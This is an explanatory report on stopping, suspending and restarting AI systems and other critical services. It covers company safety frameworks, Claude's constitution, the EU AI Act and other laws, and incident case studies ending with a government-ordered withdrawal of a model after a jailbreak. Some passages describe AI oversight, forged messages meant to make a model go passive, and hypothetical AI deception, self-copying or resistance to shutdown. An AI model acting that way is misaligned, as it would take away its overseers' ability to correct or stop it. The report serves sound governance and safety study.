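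OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns legal responsibility to one company in the United States and another in Ireland, and the Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The framework mentions response teams but does not state which role may order a stop or a restart. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment.

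If the companies have settled these matters in internal plans, they have a reason not to name the people responsible, because attackers could bribe or threaten those people. But they could publish the rules without the names, for example that any senior engineer on call can stop a model and that restarting it requires two people from different departments.

O'Brien and colleagues left the division of authority open but gave two examples. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pause production by pulling the Andon cord. In Covid-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. Before the trial could resume, the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. More people can therefore order a stop than can authorise a restart, as in the arrangement suggested earlier for the hospital.

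Neither example deals with staff who work for an attacker. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry come closer. Anthropic wants developers to ensure that, once AI can automate the work of a large research team, even insiders with the highest access get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions on everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to achieve this alone, but it plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

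Its staff can already report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. Such reports help with misconduct that lasts for weeks, but they would be too slow to stop an intruder who has taken over the officer's account. OpenAI requires several people to approve certain access to the weights of unreleased models. This protects against theft, but a corrupt employee could still do harm by leaving a dangerous service running or switching off a safe one.

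Perez adds that a stop command must be authenticated, since a system that obeys anyone who sounds plausible is easy to take over. He also discusses proposals for processors that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their licence. If the overseers disappear, the system stops without anyone ordering it to. But a failure in the licensing office would cause an outage for every customer, and an intruder there could keep a dangerous system running.

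### What Claude should do if its overseers are compromised

Anthropic also trains its Claude models to respond to this problem. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. The document says Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes involve extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

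This is a form of failing closed, with the model itself as the safeguard. It could limit what a thief gains from stealing the weights. But on the appointment line, a passive model may leave a patient without an answer. An attacker who wants that outage could forge messages from Anthropic or the hospital to try to convince Claude that its overseers have been compromised. Requiring strong evidence makes this harder, but a model that sees only text has few ways to check where a message came from.

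Perez wants the means of stopping an agent to work independently of the agent, and says the agent should not be able to decide whether a valid command binds it. Claude's constitution is compatible with this because Claude is not supposed to resist a shutdown, even by people it distrusts. Claude may decide to stop helping, but not to keep running when told to shut down. Operators should still not rely on Claude's compliance alone, because training may not have instilled it reliably.

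### When a cloud filter fails

Content filters are one case where a provider has to choose between continuity and integrity before any incident. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service fails open by default, so if the filter is down, "your request will still complete without content filtering".

The hospital should override this default, because unchecked medical advice there does far more harm than an outage. A company that uses the same service to sort its own old invoices could reasonably keep the default. Since the harm depends on how each customer uses the service, which Microsoft may not know, there is a case for making customers choose before they go live. If the default applies without notice, customers who never read the documentation will take on the same risk as those who chose it.

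Microsoft's internal rules for developers cover withdrawal in more detail. Perez reports that under the company's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, developers must describe how they would roll a system back or turn off features, and how long each change would take to reach every place where the system runs. The standard requires only a description of these controls, not that they exist. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for a particular purpose, developers must stop promoting that use, fix the problem or discontinue the system.

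### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed provisions on stopping AI systems. Most apply to high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use or which form part of certain regulated products. The listed uses include triaging emergency patients, so the appointment line might qualify because it decides which callers go to a nurse.

The Act divides the work between a provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and a deployer, which uses it:

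- Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness. The provider may achieve it through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. The Act does not make such a plan compulsory in every case.
- Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to correct it, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate.
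- Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

The hospital would be the deployer. An unexplained login and a silent monitor might give it enough reason to suspend the line, but it would have to make that judgement itself, using the provider's instructions. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger. The duty to suspend also has no exception for services that people depend on, so the hospital would need a fallback to obey the law without harming patients.

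Other duties require companies to share information about a problem, but do not ensure that anyone stops it. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, within ten if someone has died, and within two for some incidents, including serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. He also explains that a firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system normally becomes the provider and must correct faults, even if the original company still controls and runs the model.

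National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the Act gives them no power over the stop control required by Article 14. The European Commission can require providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Providers that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to restricting or withdrawing a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, although they decide for themselves whether the risks are unacceptable.

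The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products already covered by EU safety law. The Commission's power to penalise providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

### Laws elsewhere

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks from several countries and international bodies. Seven contained a binding stopping requirement, which he defined as a provision that gives someone the power to order an interruption, or a duty to carry one out or make one possible.

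| Law | What sets off a stop | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A risk, a breach of the rules, or an overseer's judgement | Provider, deployer or authority, depending on the provision |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central agency may demand it; the recipient must comply unless it has good cause |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A breach of safety duties | A minister may order the company to end the breach |
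| Vietnam, Law on AI | A serious incident | Developers and providers respond; authorities may require suspension |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a problem | The provider stops the content; regulators may suspend the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A major security threat | The provider limits functions or stops the service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee disables the label that marks AI-made content | The provider revokes the licence within 96 hours |

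Only the EU Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others restrict a service or one way of using it. China's 2026 measures let the provider choose a degraded mode. They also require the provider to keep records when it restricts or stops the service after finding a major threat, and to notify users before a service ends. Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly, giving both companies and authorities the power to suspend a system.

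Perez's count of seven excludes laws for existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and measures that suspend one user's access. A regulator could have the power to stop an AI system under a law that he did not count. He also studied what the instruments provide for, rather than how agencies use them. An agency may leave a well-drafted power unused and act on another legal basis.

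He notes that an agent can be halted at the model, its connections to tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors or the power supply. Different companies may control each of these, but he finds that none of the forty instruments provides for stopping an agent at several of them together or specifies the order in which to stop them. If the developer cuts off the hospital's model, the hospital's own program may still carry out a cancellation that the model has already ordered. He also finds that, apart from China's rule on records, none of the instruments in force requires anyone to preserve what investigators will need.

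In the United States, California and New York have concentrated on reporting. Developers in California must report critical safety incidents, and New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority. Neither law gives that authority the power to interrupt the model. Two American proposals would have gone further:

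- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives. They would also have had to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that weighs the cost of stopping.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 and not enacted, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a defined incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no restart condition.

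Perez would fill the last of these gaps by making emergency orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows they are still necessary. Each order would name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, and state what must be shown before the service resumes and who may certify that it has been.

The PAUSE Act, a failed Californian bill on companion chatbots, included a restart condition. If a user twice gave credible signs of a crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. The moderator would have been an employee or agent of the company. The safety of such a pause depends on how quickly the moderator responds, because a person in crisis may have turned to the chatbot when nobody else was available.

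## Case reports from other sectors

Policies and laws set out what an operator should do when a safeguard fails, while incident reports describe what operators did, usually with times and costs. Of the five operators in this section, one reduced its service, one had software that stopped automatically, one switched everything off, and two kept operating.

### Flight cuts during a shortage of controllers

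Air traffic controllers are a safeguard against collisions. When US government funding lapsed in October 2025, they had to work without pay. Many stopped coming to work, and the unpredictable gaps in the rosters tired those who still came.

The FAA tracks this through staffing triggers, alerts that a facility has too few controllers for its traffic. Bedford later testified to Congress that a few triggers occur on almost any day, and that controllers then slow or hold some flights. During the lapse, the number rose from single digits to more than 80 in a day.

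The evidence of actual danger was less clear. When FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford announced flight cuts, he said the system's safety measures were mostly as good as before the lapse, according to a transcript published by American Rhetoric. The signs of fatigue came from voluntary reports by airline pilots. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow, though not close enough for a near miss, and that runway incursion figures were also getting worse.

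The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines at 40 busy airports to cut scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., in four steps that rose from 4% to 10%. Controllers at short-staffed facilities could decline less essential work, such as handling practice approaches and parachute flights. Commercial space launches had to take place at night.

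The table compares the planned cuts with those in force and gives the daily triggers reported by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) and the FAA (2025).

| November 2025 | Planned cut | Cut in force | Staffing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 4% | 81 |
| 11 | 6% | 6% | 11 |
| 12 | 6% | 6% | 4 |
| 14 | 10% | 6% | 6 |
| 15 | 10% | 3% | 8 |
| 16 | 10% | 3% | 1 |
| 17 | 10% | None | Not reported |

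The order allowed a restart once funding had resumed and the FAA had "confidence the stress in the system has adequately decreased", but it set no figure for the second condition. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) says only that staffing had remained consistently sufficient. Raising and lowering the cuts in steps was sensible when nobody knew how quickly controllers would return, but airlines could not predict when the next step would come.

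Some airline executives asked whether the FAA had ordered flight cuts because it knew of risks that they did not. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford replied that the decision was the agency's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Some Airline CEOs Pushed Trump Officials to Justify Flight Cuts* (2025). House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) acknowledged that the head of the National Transportation Safety Board had called such action necessary, but they asked for the safety data and the reasoning behind the 10% reduction. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had still not released the specific data when the restrictions ended, The Independent reported.

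A controller quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic controllers warn flight cuts won't ease shutdown strain* called the cuts "performative" because the shortage was of qualified people. He seems to have been partly right. If three of a facility's ten controllers are absent, each of the others handles 43% more traffic than usual. Cutting flights by 10% lowers that increase to 29%, which helps but leaves most of the extra work.

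Airlines cancelled more than 10,000 flights between 7 and 16 November, though staff absences would have caused some cancellations anyway. Compliance had also fallen by the last full day, when airlines cancelled 0.25% of flights at the 40 airports instead of the required 3%, according to figures in the Miami Herald's *FAA closes probe into airline compliance with shutdown flight cuts*. The FAA could have sought fines of up to $75,000 for each excess flight, but it sought none and concluded that all but one airline had substantially complied.

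Bedford told Congress that the FAA had acted before conditions became acute, and he presented this as a lesson from a fatal collision near Washington in January 2025. Acting early is a reasonable policy, but it is hard to check whether it worked. Triggers peaked on the second day of the cuts and then fell as the funding lapse ended, so the return of the controllers may explain the whole improvement.

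The FAA halted departures nationwide for almost five hours on 13 November 2026, after a fault in its communications network. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, about 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and they still needed controllers, radios and radar to land. Stopping air traffic control completely would therefore have been a poor substitute for halting departures.

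### An automatic stop in UK air traffic control

At 8:32 am on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, software at the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software was designed to find the part of each route that crossed UK airspace and pass it to controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an outside panel, explains what went wrong.

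The software found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the point where it would leave. The airline's filed plan did not list the actual exit point, so the software searched for the next nearby point that the plan did list. It settled on DVL, the code for Deauville in France, but the DVL in the plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which shares that code. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK airspace long before it entered.

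The software detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. The backup took over, read the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected too, all within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies and stood in separate rooms, but they ran identical software, so the backup could protect NATS against a hardware failure but not a mistake in the program.

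Flights continued at first because the controllers' system holds four hours of flight data. Staff could also enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 for the software on a busy day. They used most of that capacity to update the data on aircraft already in the air. NATS estimates that after about two hours, changes to existing plans arrive faster than staff can enter them, so the real impact tolerance was half of what the stored data suggested.

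From 11 a.m., European air traffic managers limited flights through UK airspace to 360 an hour. They lowered the limit to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 1 p.m. Staff exempted some urgent flights.

Meanwhile, engineers kept restarting the system. The software removed a plan from the queue only after processing it, so the faulty plan stayed at the front, and each time the engineers reconnected the system, it read the plan again and disconnected. The error log did not identify the plan. An engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. The team did not call the manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer believes it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call.

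Automatic processing resumed at 2:32 p.m., and the last restrictions ended at 6:03 p.m. NATS recorded no safety incidents and estimates that about three-quarters of planned flights operated, but passengers were still waiting for replacement flights at the end of the week. Aviation News Online reports the regulator's estimates that cancellations affected 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours affected 95,000, and shorter delays affected 300,000. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines.

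NATS maintains that the software acted as it should. It says the program could not determine whether one flight plan was faulty or many, so discarding this one and continuing would have been unsafe. The manufacturer agreed, in hindsight, that the backup should not have received a plan that had just stopped the main system. The manufacturer had also failed to code a rule in NATS's specification that would have prevented the failure.

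The panel accepted that manual entry had kept flights safe. Most of its criticism concerned preparation and recovery. NATS had no single person in charge of the incident, and agreed in its own investigation that having one might have sped up the response. The panel recommended reviewing the manual fallback, engineers' rosters, software testing, and the use of identical software in backups.

The panel took cost into account when recommending improvements. NATS calculated that keeping the more specialised engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost at least £11.5 million a year. A failure on this scale once every ten years would cost an average of £7.5 million to £10 million a year, and having an engineer on site would have shortened this one by only an hour or two. The panel therefore suggested extra cover mainly for the busy summer months.

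Stopping took 20 seconds and was defensible, but most of the harm came from the six hours that followed. For the hospital, a monitor that fails closed would need to record which reply made it stop, and the engineer would need a way to set that reply aside before restarting.

### The Irish health service switches everything off

Early on 14 May 2021, criminals began encrypting computers at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. They used ransomware, software that locks files so that attackers can demand money for the key. The HSE's board and managers commissioned a review, published as PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

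The HSE decided to switch off all its systems and disconnect the national health network from the internet. According to PwC, it did so to contain the attack and assess the impact, so it made the decision before it knew how far the intruders had got. The shutdown removed the attackers' access, but staff immediately lost every system the HSE provided, including patients' records, and hospitals had to fall back on the downtime procedures described earlier.

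The attackers had first broken in on 18 March, and the HSE missed several signs of the intrusion over the next two months, as Computing's *Irish health service missed several chances to stop devastating ransomware attack* reported. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares the HSE's response times with averages for such incidents.

| Stage | HSE | Average |
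|---|---|---|
| From break-in to detection | 57 days | 207 days |
| From detection to restored service | 130 days | 70 days |

The HSE deserves less credit for the short first figure than it might seem, because it learned of the intruders only when they began locking its files. The second figure reflects how much the HSE had to rebuild. The attack affected more than 80% of its computer systems, and 31 of Ireland's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services such as surgery and radiotherapy, according to The Stack.

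Recovery would have been even harder if the attackers had not released the key. The Irish Post's *Independent report finds there was no one responsible for cybersecurity in HSE* says that a contractor confirmed on 21 May that the key worked. Staff then had to unlock each system, clean the workstations and restore the programs. By 21 September, four months after a shutdown that had taken hours, they had recovered every server and 1,075 of 1,087 applications.

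PwC found that the release of the decryption key and the simplicity of the attack helped limit the damage. It also found that the HSE had no senior person responsible for cybersecurity, no written instructions for responding to an attack, and almost no plans for recovering from one on this scale. PwC mostly criticised years of poor preparation and did not determine whether a partial shutdown would have worked. The HSE had little basis for trying one because it had no plan for isolating a single region or group of systems.

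The HSE's chief executive said at the report's launch there was no indication that any patient had died because of the attack, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. This is weak reassurance because delayed cancer treatment can shorten a life years later, and nobody would trace the death to a particular week without computers. The statistical studies discussed later address this question by comparing large numbers of patients.

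### DigiNotar and the Dutch government's websites

The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued certificates for ordinary websites and many Dutch government sites. In the summer of 2011 an intruder reached its certificate-issuing servers and created at least 531 false certificates, including one that could be used to impersonate any Google site. The security company Fox-IT investigated for the government and published its final report in 2012.

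DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July. It hired outside specialists and revoked what it believed were all the false certificates, but missed the one for Google. It told neither the public nor the browser makers, and carried on as normal for another 41 days, until an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser reported a strange warning. By then, Fox-IT found, someone had used the certificate to intercept connections from around 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The interception may have exposed those users' email.

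DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, and browser makers prepared to reject everything the company had issued. This was a problem for the Dutch government because citizens logged in to public services through sites with DigiNotar certificates, and government computers used the certificates to exchange data automatically. People who saw a warning could telephone the office instead, but automatic data exchange would stop once the computers no longer accepted the certificates.

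The government initially believed that the intruder had not reached the separate system for government certificates. At its request, Mozilla exempted those certificates from the ban. Fox-IT's early findings cast doubt on this belief. In the early hours of 3 September, the interior minister announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and was taking over its operations. Mozilla ended the exemption. Microsoft also withdrew its trust, but at the government's request it delayed the automatic update in the Netherlands for a week so that public bodies could replace their certificates.

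Continuing for those few extra days was more defensible than DigiNotar's silence. The government had told the public about the danger, the delay had a limit, and staff were using the time to find replacements. The delay still exposed users to a risk that nobody could measure. Fox-IT found no false government certificate but could not rule one out, because the intruder had controlled all the issuing servers and tampered with logs stored on them. As with the hospital's silent monitor, some of the evidence that the system was sound came from the system itself.

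A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates disasters and serious incidents, concluded in 2012 that senior public officials had paid too little attention to digital security. If the government had already held spare certificates from a second authority, it could have dropped DigiNotar on the first day, with much less harm to the public.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

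Knight Capital was a large US stockbroker whose computers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 it set out to install new software on eight servers, but a technician missed one and no colleague checked the work. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened next in a 2013 order against the firm.

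The new program reused a switch that had once started an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but never deleted it. The switch started the new program on seven servers, but on the eighth it still started the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. When the market opened on 1 August, that server kept buying and selling long after customers' orders had been filled.

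Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the order router. But these emails were not designed as alarms, and staff did not generally read such messages as they arrived.

Once trading began, technical staff looked for the cause while the router kept running. In one attempted repair, they removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because those servers also began to run the old function. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

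Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Its revenue the year before was about $1.4 billion, less than $6 million per trading day, so each minute of the fault cost almost as much as two days without revenue. On these figures, stopping the router at the first sign of unexplained trading would have been right even if nine out of ten such alarms were false.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff during a serious problem, and no adequate automatic check that the orders leaving the router matched those going in. Knight had a limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected that limit to any system that could block further orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It needed $400 million from investors within days of the losses, and merged with a competitor the next year.

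Knight's failed repair matters to AI operators because they usually try returning to the previous version first, and at Knight that version contained the fault. Stopping the system before choosing a version would have avoided the mistake, because a wrong choice does no damage while nothing is running.

### What the cases share, and what they cannot show

| Case | Delay before the service stopped or was cut | Time until normal service | Main reported consequence |
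|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | About five weeks of unpaid work | 10 days | More than 10,000 cancelled flights |
| NATS | 20 seconds | 9.5 hours, plus a week's backlog | £75 million to £100 million |
| HSE | 57 days from the break-in | 130 days | 31 hospitals cancelled services |
| DigiNotar | 41 days from discovery to disclosure | Never | Connections from 300,000 addresses exposed |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | No single date | $460 million |

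In every case except NATS, somebody had signs of trouble well before the operator acted. Pilots had reported tired controllers, the HSE had missed signs of its intruders, DigiNotar knew of a break-in, and Knight's staff had received the emails. The operators lacked a rule requiring someone to act on those signs. A hospital could have the same problem if its monitor logs an error that nobody has to act on.

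The capacity of the fallback largely determined how much disruption a stop caused. NATS's typists could process less than a tenth of the normal flow, and the Dutch government had no replacement certificates ready. Several organisations also lacked clear responsibilities or procedures. NATS had no single incident manager, the HSE had nobody in overall charge of cybersecurity, and Knight's staff had no procedure for halting the router. Each of these weaknesses is easier to fix before an incident than during one, which supports the advice on preparation from O'Brien and colleagues and from NIST.

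The cases give much weaker evidence about whether to stop, because they became famous for going badly. A trading firm that runs for 45 minutes with a harmless fault does not receive an SEC order, and nobody appoints a panel when a flight-plan system stops and recovers in five minutes. These five failures therefore cannot show how often continuing to run turns out well or how often stopping does little harm.

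There is also no record of what would have happened under a different response. If the NATS software had sent the impossible route to controllers, one of them might have noticed it within seconds or lost track of an aircraft. Without the FAA's cuts, there might still have been no accident. If the HSE had disconnected only some of its hospitals, the attackers might have lost their access anyway or spread further. Investigators also know the outcome, so one batch of 97 emails looks to them like an obvious warning, but it could not have looked that way to staff who routinely received such messages.

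Knight comes closest to allowing an estimate of how much an earlier stop would have limited the losses, because its losses grew by the minute. If they had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. The other cases allow no such estimate. None of the five inquiries describes an employee who was secretly working for an attacker, so they can't be used to test the suggestion that one person should be able to stop a service while two must agree to restart it.

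## Case reports of public AI services withdrawn, rolled back or restricted

Auditors, regulators and independent panels investigated most of the failures in other sectors. When an AI company withdraws a product, the record usually consists of the company's explanation and press reports quoting unnamed officials or employees. The fullest record concerns two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 under a US government order. Anthropic and the government both gave accounts of the events, but disagreed about how much danger there was.

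### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Fable 5 was for general use. From launch, it passed high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

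Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

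Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. The models were still running when a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the call.

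### Why a rule about nationality cut off everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

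In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A restriction by country would have been easier to apply than one by nationality, because a company can estimate a user's location from an IP address but can't tell from it whether an engineer in Boston is Canadian or American. In 2023, when Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT's handling of personal data, OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks and kept it running elsewhere.

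Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, notes that people also reach a model indirectly, through their employer's internal tools and automated agents. So an allowlist would have had to cover everyone who could send work to the model through an approved customer.

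Better preparation might not have kept Fable 5 online. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the order would effectively force the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the government wanted a withdrawal and used a restriction on foreigners to achieve it.

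### What customers lost

Every other Anthropic model stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the company's most capable alternative for most customers. Fable 5 had been public for less than four days, so few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it. This case fits O'Brien and colleagues' observation, illustrated with Tay and Galactica, that early withdrawals are easier.

Some customers may have depended on the model without choosing it, because their software automatically adopts the newest version. Greenberg Traurig advised firms to search for every model name, alias and routing rule that could still lead to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and to check any replacement against their contracts, data rules and validation procedures before sending work to it. For the hospital, that would mean testing Opus 4.8 with its questions about fasting and tablets before letting it answer patients.

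The Glasswing partners lost a model that was harder to replace. They were using Mythos 5 to find software flaws before attackers did, and no weaker model could fully do that job. The order therefore removed a defensive tool as well as a possible weapon. Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption, but its accounts include no figure for their losses, so the cost of the withdrawal is unknown.

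### The case for the order

Officials had reason to take a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards more seriously than a bypass of an ordinary chatbot's. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. At least five companies besides Amazon had contacted senior officials about Fable 5.

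The administration also distrusted Anthropic's response. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking claimed that Anthropic at first refused to act on Amazon's report. A source close to the company denied this. Another source said the government would not have intervened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

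Weeks earlier, the government had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign company, which the White House alleged had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's side said it had withdrawn the access when asked. A separate dispute over military use of Claude had strained relations, although a White House official called it unrelated. This history makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far the jailbreak alone explains the order.

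### The case against it

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

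The company also argued that the order set an impossible standard. Before release, it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, it said, that standard would essentially halt all new releases from the leading developers.

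Anthropic's last complaint was about procedure. The letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the company had heard only verbal evidence. The company says the government explicitly approved the release, though a source close to the company said only that the government had been told and had not objected. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

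Several security specialists sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Other experts wrote to the administration that leading models from rival companies had the same weakness.

### Weighing the two cases

Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak that Amazon found, because its comparison names the models, including competitors' products, and anyone with the report could repeat it. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, while preparing to sell shares to the public. A US official told Axios that the government had also run tests, but without published results nobody can compare the two.

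The government's stronger argument would be about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. An outside team got past the safeguards within two days of the release, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. That is some evidence that other teams would too, perhaps in ways that reached the model's most dangerous abilities. Even if this jailbreak did no harm, Amazon's finding should raise the estimated probability of a compromise in the expected-cost model, though neither side estimated by how much.

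A less drastic response might have been to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 and let Fable 5 continue handling everything else. But the classifiers would have had to recognise those requests, and Amazon had just shown a way to bypass them. The hospital had the same problem when its degraded mode relied on the suspect monitor. Restricting access to approved organisations would have avoided this problem, because access would have depended on who the users were rather than how the classifiers judged their requests. The government approved such an arrangement two weeks later.

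### The staged return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks reached an impasse two days later with the controls still in place. Anthropic's own chronology rules out the claim in some secondary accounts that the models returned on 18 June.

On 26 June the government gave its first approval, which allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the set comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own products the next day. Anthropic was still working to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. The general public had been without Fable 5 for almost 19 days.

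Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense because it relies mainly on a short list of trusted users, which Amazon's finding did not affect, while Fable 5 relies on classifiers that have to work against anyone.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic made more changes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

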